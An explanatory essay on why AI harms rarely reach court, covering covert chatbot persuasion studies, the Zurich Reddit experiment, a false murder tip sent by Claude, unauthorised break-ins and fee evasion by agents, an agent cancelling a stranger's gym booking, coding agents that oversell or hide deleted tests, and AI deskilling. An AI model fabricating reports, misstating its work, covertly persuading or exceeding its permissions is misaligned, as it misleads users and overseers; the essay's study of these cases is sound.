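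A pilot by the same team supports this explanation. In the third week, before the test on basic income, Velez and colleagues gave some participants' chatbots a hidden instruction to stress the mental health benefits of social media and gave the rest an instruction to be balanced. They then paid all participants to discuss social media. The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of eight weeks of occasional remarks about basic income. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

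Users also raise the subject themselves when they shop. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used search, which listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books, 61.2% did. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide the promotion, the share fell to 40.7%, and only 14.6% of those shoppers reported any bias.

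| Experiment | How the subject came up | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Biased autocomplete | Everyone wrote about it | Nearly 0.5 points out of 5 |
| Covert praise of social media | The researchers paid people to discuss it | 0.17 SD |
| Covert promotion of books | Everyone was choosing a book | 40.7% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% using search |
| Covert remarks on basic income | Only if a conversation offered an opening | 0.034 SD |
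| Overt argument on basic income | Everyone discussed it | 0.36 SD |

The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of the gap between the last two rows. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD for each person reached, which is only a fifth of the overt effect. Covert arguments were also much shorter. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. People whose conversations had more openings for arguments received more than twice as many, but their views moved no further.

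The effect probably also depends on how recent the conversation was. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.14 SD per person reached among people whose conversations had included an opening in the day before the final survey. Those people may have differed from the rest in other ways, but an effect that fades over time would also fit the social-media pilot.

The claim that meaningful persuasion must be overt is therefore too broad. Covert persuasion can work well when people are already writing, asking or shopping with the subject in mind, but it works poorly when a chatbot has to slip a remark into a conversation about something else. This is fairly reassuring for politics, because people rarely raise it with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51%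 of American conversations with Claude, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

Velez and colleagues add that people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. People who ask a chatbot how to vote seem less likely to fit that description. Such requests are rare, but they are where a biased model is most likely to sway someone.

### A million changed votes and no plaintiff

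Even 0.034 SD can matter if it applies to enough people. Suppose that opinions on a proposal follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the line between supporters and opponents runs through the middle. The height of the curve there is 0.399 per standard deviation. If everyone shifts by 0.034 SD in the same direction, the share who cross the line is about

0.034 × 0.399 = 0.0136, or 1.4%.

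Among 100 million users, that is 1.4 million people. The confidence interval around the estimate gives a range from zero to about 2.8 million.

The calculation assumes that the public is evenly divided. If the line were one standard deviation from the middle, only about 0.8% would cross it. Fewer people would also cross if the public were polarised, with few people near the middle. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot argues the same side to everyone. In the experiment, it argued against each person's own view. In an evenly divided country, that would push as many people one way as the other and leave the total unchanged. The calculation also assumes that ordinary users would see as many arguments as the participants, who were paid to keep chatting and saw prompts to discuss the economy.

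The experiment's own question about a $1,500 monthly payment produced a similar but less precise estimate. Support moved 1 percentage point towards the side the chatbot argued for, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

None of the 1.4 million could prove that the chatbot had changed their minds. If support rises from 50% to 51.4%, the probability that the chatbot made the difference for any one supporter is 1 − 50/51.4, or about 3%. Reading the transcripts would help only a little, because they would show who had received an argument but not which recipients would have changed their minds anyway. The people who changed sides would also have moved only slightly, from just against to just in favour, and would have little reason to remember it.

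Shoppers would have a better chance of winning a lawsuit. With the search page as the baseline, the probability that the openly promotional chatbot caused a shopper's choice of a sponsored book is 1 − 22.4/61.2, or 63%, which is enough for a civil court. For the chatbot that hid its aim, the probability is 1 − 22.4/40.7, or 45%, which is not enough. A seller that hid the chatbot's aim would therefore lose some sales but be protected from lawsuits based on group rates.

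The shopper would still need a loss to sue over. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others, and most people who had chosen to keep their book rather than take $1 still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship. A real shop might promote whichever books earned it the most, but the shopper would lose a dollar or two on one e-book.

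A public authority could treat undisclosed promotion as a deceptive practice without identifying any of these shoppers. But a seller could end the deception by adding a label, and labels had little effect in this experiment. When the researchers told people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books as sponsored, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the label.

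### Does the effect wash out?

Sceptics have good reasons to treat 0.034 SD as negligible. Velez and colleagues compare it to the effect of campaign advertisements on how people rate a candidate, which political scientists also consider small, and they expect even less movement on a polarised issue or in a high-profile election. The weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect built up over time, and the results on social media suggest that it would fade once the chatbot stopped. Other chatbots, advertisements and conversations with friends might also push people the other way.

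Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects measured in studies have appeared in the real world.

These arguments count strongly against the fear that chatbots will secretly convert whole populations, but they are less convincing about small effects in a close vote. A 1.4% shift would be hard to detect in a real election because nobody knows what the result would have been without it. Velez and colleagues could barely detect the shift in their study, even with more than 2,500 respondents and a control group. Opposing influences cancel out only if they are about equally strong, and a company with a very large share of users may face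 no opposing influence of similar strength. A company could also keep its instruction in place until election day, so that the effect had no time to fade.

Mor Naaman, a researcher on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania might be enough to change an election. To sway that many at a rate of 1.4%, a chatbot would need about 1.5 million voters there among its users, all receiving the same slant. A popular service could plausibly have that many, but this would change the outcome only if the election were close.

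Outsiders might detect the instruction even if they could not measure its effect. A slant has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send it the same prompts repeatedly and look for changes. A blatant slant is easy to spot. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments.

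### The secret experiment on Reddit

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in research. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion without users' consent on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their view.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments from the team's AI accounts. For each post, the team generated sixteen possible replies, used a model to choose the best, and published it after a random delay. For some replies, other models first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from the poster's earlier writing.

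In 43% of the comments, the AI also falsely claimed a personal identity or experience to give itself authority. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers wrote in their draft paper that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. iAfrica says they also reported that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by deltas. The team abandoned the paper, and invented life stories may have earned some of those deltas.

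The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it. They contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Several consequences followed:

- Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers.
- The principal investigator received a warning, although the university stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).
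- The researchers agreed not to publish their results and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The university's ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment beforehand, but 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee's decisions were not legally binding.

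None of these measures compensated the users. Reddit had the clearest legal complaint, because its user agreement prohibits such conduct. The people who had argued with the accounts had a weaker case, though some had unusually good evidence. Anyone who awarded a delta had stated publicly, at the time, that a particular comment changed their mind, which is far better proof of causation than anyone in the basic-income experiment could offer. The false identities also make the deception plain. But these users lacked a financial loss. A new opinion about public transport has no price, and an assault survivor who had confided in an account posing as another survivor could claim mostly for distress.

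Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts, so it might eventually have removed them even if the researchers had not confessed. But the people who argued with those accounts would not have learned from the removal that they had been talking to a machine. A political campaign or a company running the same operation would have no reason to tell them.

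## A false police tip and other deception that leaves no claimant

The people on Reddit found out that AI accounts had deceived them only because the researchers admitted it. Similarly, in October 2026 the Philadelphia police found out about a false murder tip when the company whose model had written it contacted them.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model was working on a page of PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases. The page mentioned a killing and had a form for people with information, which Claude filled in and sent.

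Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in or opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything harmful, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing the company's report, notes that the website gave no description of the perpetrator. Claude also asked the police to contact it but left the name and contact fields empty.

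The tip went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and never reached homicide investigators. It does not seem to have diverted any police resources, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*.

### Eighty-one days

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police say the company told them on 7 October, although Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. The report also describes Claude running commands on other organisations' servers and reaching data that normally required a fee. Anthropic says there that all these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

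The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". For 81 days their records had contained an invented witness account of a real killing, and a detective reading it would have found nothing on the form to show that software wrote it. The department also told Anthropic to stop such incidents from affecting city systems without the city's knowledge. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it, so an incident-reporting rule whose deadline ran from discovery could have shortened the delay by nine days at most.

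The company had been searching its logs for more serious misconduct that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three break-ins at real organisations. In August, while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluation group, staff came across a batch of transcripts that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then ran a filter over roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. The company found nothing else as serious as the break-ins, and published these results 19 days before it discovered the tip. A search for hacking could easily miss the tip because it was a polite message on a public form.

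The tip was an anonymous message in the police's spam, and nobody outside Anthropic was likely to find it unless the company disclosed it. Bot Mutiny quotes a statement from Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

### Who could have sued?

The City of Philadelphia has the most obvious complaint. It could argue that Anthropic was careless to let a model act on random live websites without forbidding it to submit forms. But no investigator relied on the tip, and the city lost little except the time its staff later spent checking their records. Even if detectives had wasted a week on it, American courts often refuse to let a government recover the cost of ordinary police work unless a statute allows it.

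Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing you have none. Claude's message fits that description closely, but a prosecutor would need a defendant who knew the tip was false. Anthropic's staff did not know about the tip, and a model is not a legal person.

The tip named nobody. If it had named a neighbour and detectives had questioned him, he might have considered suing for defamation, which covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. Many states protect people who give the police information in good faith, but it is unclear whether a company whose software invented the information would be protected too. He would also have had trouble finding out whom to sue, because the police could have told him only that the tip was anonymous.

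The murder victim's relatives could claim only for distress, and the police have not publicly said which homicide the tip concerned. Other residents benefit from a working tip line, but that shared interest would not give them standing in federal court. A consumer-protection suit would also be a poor fit because Anthropic was not selling the police anything.

Some unintended actions by AI agents do lead to lawsuits. ABC News reports that a group sued OpenAI after its agents allegedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, at about the same time. A break-in usually leaves its victim with systems to check and repair, so a loss is easier to show than it was in Philadelphia.

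### What counts as deception by a model

People usually define lying by what the speaker believes and intends, which is hard to establish for a model. A definition based on behaviour avoids the problem. A model deceives someone when three things are true:

- Its output, including what it leaves out, would lead a reasonable reader to believe something false.
- The model had information that contradicted that belief, in its instructions, its tool results or its own reasoning.
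- The false belief helps the model complete a task, win approval or reach some other goal.

Researchers can test whether an agent deceives to reach a goal by changing its rewards. If the agent falsely reports success when only a report of success earns a reward, but accurately reports failure when either report earns the same reward, the reward probably explains the false report.

This definition excludes honest error, where the model had no better information. It also excludes much of what Anthropic calls "persistence", working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one such case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. That was misaligned, but it did not depend on anyone believing something false. The break-ins did not either, and Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of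 what it had done.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute produced a much clearer example of deception. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs. In the most serious, an agent invented online personas to get malicious code into a real software project.

| Case | Misleading? | Did the model have contrary information? | Did a goal depend on it? | Label |
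|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot repeats a wrong date from its only source | Yes | No | No | Honest error |
| Claude takes a token to avoid a fee | No | Not relevant | No | Working around a restriction |
| Claude invents a murder tip | Yes | Yes | No sign of one | Fabrication |
| An agent invents personas to spread code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deception |

Fabrication is the best label for the Philadelphia tip. Claude had seen nobody near the scene, and the page gave no description of a person. But its task was to produce an example, and that was done once it sent the form, whether or not the police believed the tip. The tip also asked for a reply but left no contact details, which looks more like copying the usual format of a tip than trying to mislead a detective. Anthropic similarly says that Claude seems only to have been producing example content, though it adds that its view may change.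 The company has an interest in the milder label, and outsiders have not published a review of the full transcript.

"Persistence" does not describe the tip well, because nothing had blocked Claude and its instructions allowed it to use forms. Claude failed to recognise that it should not enter an example in a form on a page about a real murder.

Someone who counts every knowing falsehood as deception would classify the tip differently, but a detective who believed it would have been just as badly misled either way. The label matters more in court, because fraud, unlike negligence, requires a knowing or reckless falsehood. Anthropic's instructions might well have fallen short of reasonable care, but a negligence claim would still have failed because there were no damages.

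### Work that an agent only says it has finished

Anyone who knew where the Philadelphia tip came from could tell it was false. A user is less likely to catch a false statement in an otherwise accurate report, especially when the report covers work they delegated because they lacked the time or skill to do it.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for such reports in about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are models that write and edit software. Using real work avoided evaluation awareness, where a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. The sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff. A language model graded each transcript against detailed rules, which the researchers had refined by checking individual sessions.

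They looked for "overselling", such as calling unfinished work done, overstating certainty or concealing errors, and for agents weakening the review of their own work without permission. They counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

| Severe cases | Public dataset | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
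| Weakening review | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

In one session, an agent was converting a set of software tests to a new format and deleted one that it could not convert. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its report to the user it wrote "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick, and listed 16 converted tests in the affected file. To learn that a test was missing, the user would have to inspect the code changes, which is work many people use an agent to avoid.

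This example fits the definition of deception fairly well, since the omission made a partly failed task look complete. Not all overselling is deception, because an agent that overstates its certainty may just be wrong. The rates are specific to these users and projects. Severe overselling was about 18 times as common in the public dataset as in Transluce's own sessions, and different models worked on different tasks, so Zhang warns against using the figures to compare models. Even so, a rate of 1.8% would mean 18,000 severe cases in every million sessions.

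Anthropic has produced similar behaviour in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. These case studies show what models can do in constructed scenarios, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives a better idea of how often people notice. The chatbot that hid its promotion raised the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book by 18.3 percentage points compared with the search page. Among a million shoppers, that would be 183,000 additional sponsored choices. If these shoppers were as likely as the rest to notice bias (14.6%), about 27,000 would notice it and 156,000 would not.

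Sometimes the person harmed never sees the model's output. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. Without being told to, the agent cancelled the booking of the person at the top of the list. The agent did not deceive that person, since it told them nothing. But someone who loses a place on a waiting list will probably blame the gym or their own mistake.

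### Why nobody calls a lawyer

Before consulting a lawyer, a person has to notice a loss, suspect that someone else caused it and think it worth pursuing. Successful deception keeps the victim from noticing the loss. The owner of the software has a report that the work is complete, and the shopper has a book that seems a sensible choice. If the software fails a year later, its owner may blame a programmer who changed it in the meantime.

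Even a vague suspicion is of little use, because a company rarely has to hand over its records before someone has sued. A fraud complaint in federal court must also detail the circumstances, including what was said, when and why it was false. A shopper who only suspects that a chatbot promoted one book too heavily cannot supply these details. The evidence needed, such as an instruction to favour sponsored products, is in the seller's files.

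Victims of deception would also be more likely than victims of flattery to complain if they knew what had happened. The man who never apologised after the Christmas quarrel might defend the chatbot's opinion even if he learned how it was trained, but a software owner who learned that an agent had deleted a test and reported success would probably be angry at once. Telling victims of deception what happened could therefore noticeably increase the number who sue.

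### When the time to sue runs out

Some people do find out eventually, but they may be too late to sue. Every American state sets deadlines, known as statutes of limitations. Pennsylvania generally allows two years for negligence and fraud, and one year for defamation.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a test in March 2026 and reports that all is well. That month, a fault that the test would have caught starts losing a firm's customer orders. The firm notices in June 2028. If a two-year limit for suing began with the first lost order, it expired in March 2028.

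Many states soften this with a discovery rule, which starts the limitations period only when the plaintiff knew, or reasonably should have known, of the injury and its cause. The firm would then have until June 2030. But the developer could argue that the firm should have known much earlier, because the deletion was visible in the code from the first day. A complete transcript can therefore help the firm prove what the agent did and help the developer argue that the deadline has passed.

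A defendant who actively hides a wrong can also lose the protection of the filing deadline. This exception fits a seller that told its chatbot to conceal sponsorship, but is less certain to apply to a developer that did not know what its agent reported. Courts would have to decide whether a model's false statement counts as concealment by the company, and some courts require an act of concealment separate from the original deception.

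Rights created by statute may have no general discovery rule. In *Rotkiske v. Klemm* (2019), a debt collector won a judgment against a man after sending the court papers to an address where he no longer lived. He found out more than five years later, when a lender refused him a mortgage. The Supreme Court held that, under the wording of a federal debt-collection law, his one-year deadline to sue had started with the violation. It did not decide whether fraud by the collector could have extended the deadline, because the man had not properly raised that argument. If Congress used similar wording in a law that let users sue over covert persuasion, many of their claims would expire before they learned of them.

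Public authorities have deadlines too. Florida's Attorney General generally has four years from a violation of the state's deceptive-practices law to sue, or two years from the last payment in the transaction if that is later. That is longer than many private plaintiffs get, but the period can run out before the state discovers the deception. By the time the state does, the developer may also have deleted the logs and withdrawn the model, leaving an expert with nothing to rerun.

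## Loss of skill, independent judgment and variety of ideas

Loss of skill usually builds up over hundreds of exchanges with an AI that may each have been useful, so an expert can't trace it to a single action, as they could with a software test that an agent deleted. People may even do better work than before while they have the AI, so researchers have to test what people can do without it to detect the loss.

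Florida alleges that ChatGPT weakens its users' critical thinking, so a court may soon have to weigh the evidence on this question. Much of that evidence comes from schools and universities, where three randomized trials reported in 2026 had three different results.

### Three trials of AI tutors

At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues put 30 instructors into groups that taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose half of the instructors to add an AI study assistant in the autumn of 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew its answers from the course's own materials. In October 2026 the researchers reported, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, that it seemed to lower students' grades. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in sections without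 it, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Across all courses the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate was less certain.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (June 2026) describes a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the maths classrooms to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons. In those lessons, the teacher set the goal, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. On tests set by an outside firm, these classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

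The longest of the three trials, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), randomly assigned whole grades within 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy, a practice website, during daily remedial maths sessions. The site came with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Students' scores rose slightly.

| | Maryland | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
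| Students | 2,379 undergraduates | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older | Pupils behind in maths |
| Length | One semester | Eight weeks | Two school years |
| Comparison group | Same or similar courses without the assistant | Ordinary maths lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions, some with other software |
| Outcome | Final grades | Outside maths test | School district's maths test |
| Effect | −0.37 SD | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to 0.08 SD per year |
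| Use of the AI | About 15% ever used it | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | 96% tried it, but the median pupil used it on a third of practice days |

The last row makes the Maryland result hard to believe as it stands. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, and 15% of them did, it must have lowered each user's grade by 0.37/0.15, or about 2.5 SD. That would drop an average student below 99% of the class. Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that large effects from a tool few students opened are implausible on their face.

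The instructors may have run their courses differently once they had the assistant, which would affect every student. Recorded participation in online quizzes, assignments and discussions fell by 0.90 SD, far more than a few users could explain. The result could also be due to chance, since one or two unusual instructors out of 30 can affect it a lot. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Maryland's provost said the study had produced no clear findings, and the university is still holding off on a wider release.

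The Tennessee gains are easier to believe but hard to attribute to the AI. Earlier research found similar gains from Khan Academy without a tutor. Pupils messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use Khanmigo as a good tutor, but that most students don't.

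Google tested its own product, Gemini, in Sierra Leone. Teachers there built lessons around it, so pupils could hardly avoid using it. Gemini answered with guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. At Maryland, about 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The Maryland assistant had a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors were still using that mode at the end of the term. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started out stronger benefited more. The gain grew by 0.195 SD for each SD of starting ability, so a pupil one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD.

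A larger trial supports the idea that the teacher's design matters. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors build their own AI tools and randomly assigned classes to introduce them immediately or at least a term later. The tools included coaches that asked questions, simulated clients to interview and exam practice. In supervised exams without AI, scores rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 SD when they compared students. The instructors were volunteers with considerable technical help. After registering their plans, the researchers also decided to exclude classes whose exams allowed AI, though an exam without AI is the right test of whether students learned anything they could use on their own.

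The clearest evidence of harm comes from an earlier experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low describe. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. But restricting AI can also make students do worse. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor to prepare for an exam, and access raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use the tutor from the start did significantly better than those who had to read on their own first.

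Florida could cite the Maryland trial, and OpenAI could answer with the one across 19 universities. Neither trial measured general critical thinking or tested ordinary use of ChatGPT. A student who sued over a low grade and blamed an AI tutor would have an even weaker case, because American courts since the 1970s have almost always rejected claims of "educational malpractice", partly because they can't tell how much a student would have learned from better teaching.

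### Doctors who had used an AI detector

Professionals who already have a skill might lose it by practising it less attentively. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctors, called endoscopists, look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality.

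Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI was an image detector that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy, so the result may not apply to people who talk to language models.

The researchers looked only at examinations done without the detector. In the three months before it arrived, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

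According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had the detector, they chose at random which examinations would use it, so the doctors were not saving the difficult patients for the AI. But the study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists other explanations that a before-and-after design does not rule out, such as the season, a longer trend or a change in the kind of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

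Detection fell most in the centres that had started with the highest rates, which surprised the researchers. That might mean that skilled doctors have more skill to lose, but it could also be chance, because a centre that happens to have three unusually good months will tend to fall back afterwards with or without AI.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI polyp detector, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

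| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

With the AI, only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the period with AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure, adjusted for other factors, was 0.69, below that whole range. The studies counted different growths, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps doctors pay less attention when a detector they are used to is off, and recover once it is removed permanently. The Norwegian trial had no control group either, and a year or more of extra practice could have hidden some loss of skill among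 the less experienced doctors.

### The patient with a missed growth

Suppose the Polish result is right and the detector caused the whole fall. A woman has a colonoscopy without AI at one of the centres, the doctor finds nothing, and three years later she has cancer. She believes the doctor would have found the growth if the centre had never bought the detector.

If 400 of 1,000 patients like her have an adenoma, doctors find it in 284 of them at the old rate and miss it in 116. At the new rate they find it in 224 and miss it in 176, which is 60 more than before. The probability that the loss of skill explains any one patient's missed adenoma is therefore 60/176, or 34%. It would exceed 50% only if fewer than 344 of the 1,000 had an adenoma. The true number is uncertain because nobody counted the adenomas that doctors missed.

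If a video of her examination showed an obvious growth passing across the screen, she could sue the doctor for ordinary carelessness. To blame the AI, she would need to show that the same doctor would have noticed the growth two years earlier, and the video couldn't show that. Her claim against the detector's maker would also be odd because the detector was switched off during her examination, so she would be arguing that it injured her by helping her doctor examine other patients.

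### Do people's ideas become more alike?

Testing people one at a time would miss some losses, such as a loss of variety across their work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them request plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more like one another.

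AI can improve each person's work while making the group less likely to find the right idea. Suppose a foundation receives 100 research proposals, and each applicant, working alone, has a 1% chance of thinking of an unusual approach that turns out to be right. The chance that at least one proposal contains it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Now suppose AI makes every proposal better written, which pleases the applicants, but cuts each applicant's chance of thinking of that approach to 0.2%. The chance that at least one proposal contains it falls to 18%.

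Peterson (2024) models the problem over time in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. People in the model can learn from AI, which mostly returns mainstream views, or pay more to search the full range of what is known. When AI makes mainstream views 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. This result assumes that AI answers cluster around mainstream views, a tendency developers can change. It also depends on how quickly people notice that unusual knowledge has become valuable.

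Other experiments suggest that the clustering is avoidable. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to think of new uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier ideas, some from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied but didn't make individual ideas more creative, which is roughly the reverse of what happened with the stories. Wan and Kalman (2025) repeated the story experiment using plots from ten AI personas with different backgrounds and tastes. The resulting stories were as varied as those written without AI.

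The way developers train models may be part of the cause. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) compared essays that people wrote alone, with help from the original GPT-3, and with help from InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike. The similarity came from the text the model contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. These were small experiments with models that are now old, and nobody has shown that a whole society's ideas have narrowed. A biased autocomplete can also pull people's opinions in one direction, but even an unbiased model can make people's writing more alike if it is popular and gives most of them similar suggestions.

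### Is a lost skill a sign of misalignment?

For lost skills, the two halves of the definition of misalignment (what developers intend and what serves the people affected) can give different answers.

The colonoscopy detector easily passes the first half, because it found growths as its makers intended. If some doctors became less alert without it, that is an ordinary side effect of a useful tool. Calling it misalignment would make it hard to explain why a calculator is aligned. The Maryland assistant is a harder case. It gave solutions to students who asked for them, but the university had built it to help students learn. Much of the fault, if there was any, lay in a default setting that instructors could have changed.

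Sameness of ideas looks more like a true alignment failure, at least where feedback training produces it. No developer intended to make essays alike, no user asked for it, and it resembles how training on approval produced flattery. Yet each suggestion may be good on its own, and the fault appears only when someone compares thousands of them. A model that discouraged people from working things out for themselves, because dependent users come back more often, would fail both halves of the definition, but none of these experiments tested for that behavior.

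A broad definition also has a drawback, because a model that must protect its users' skills will sometimes have to refuse their requests. Khanmigo withheld answers for good educational reasons, and most pupils didn't talk to it much. Adults would find the same treatment insulting, and could switch to a chatbot that complies with their requests.

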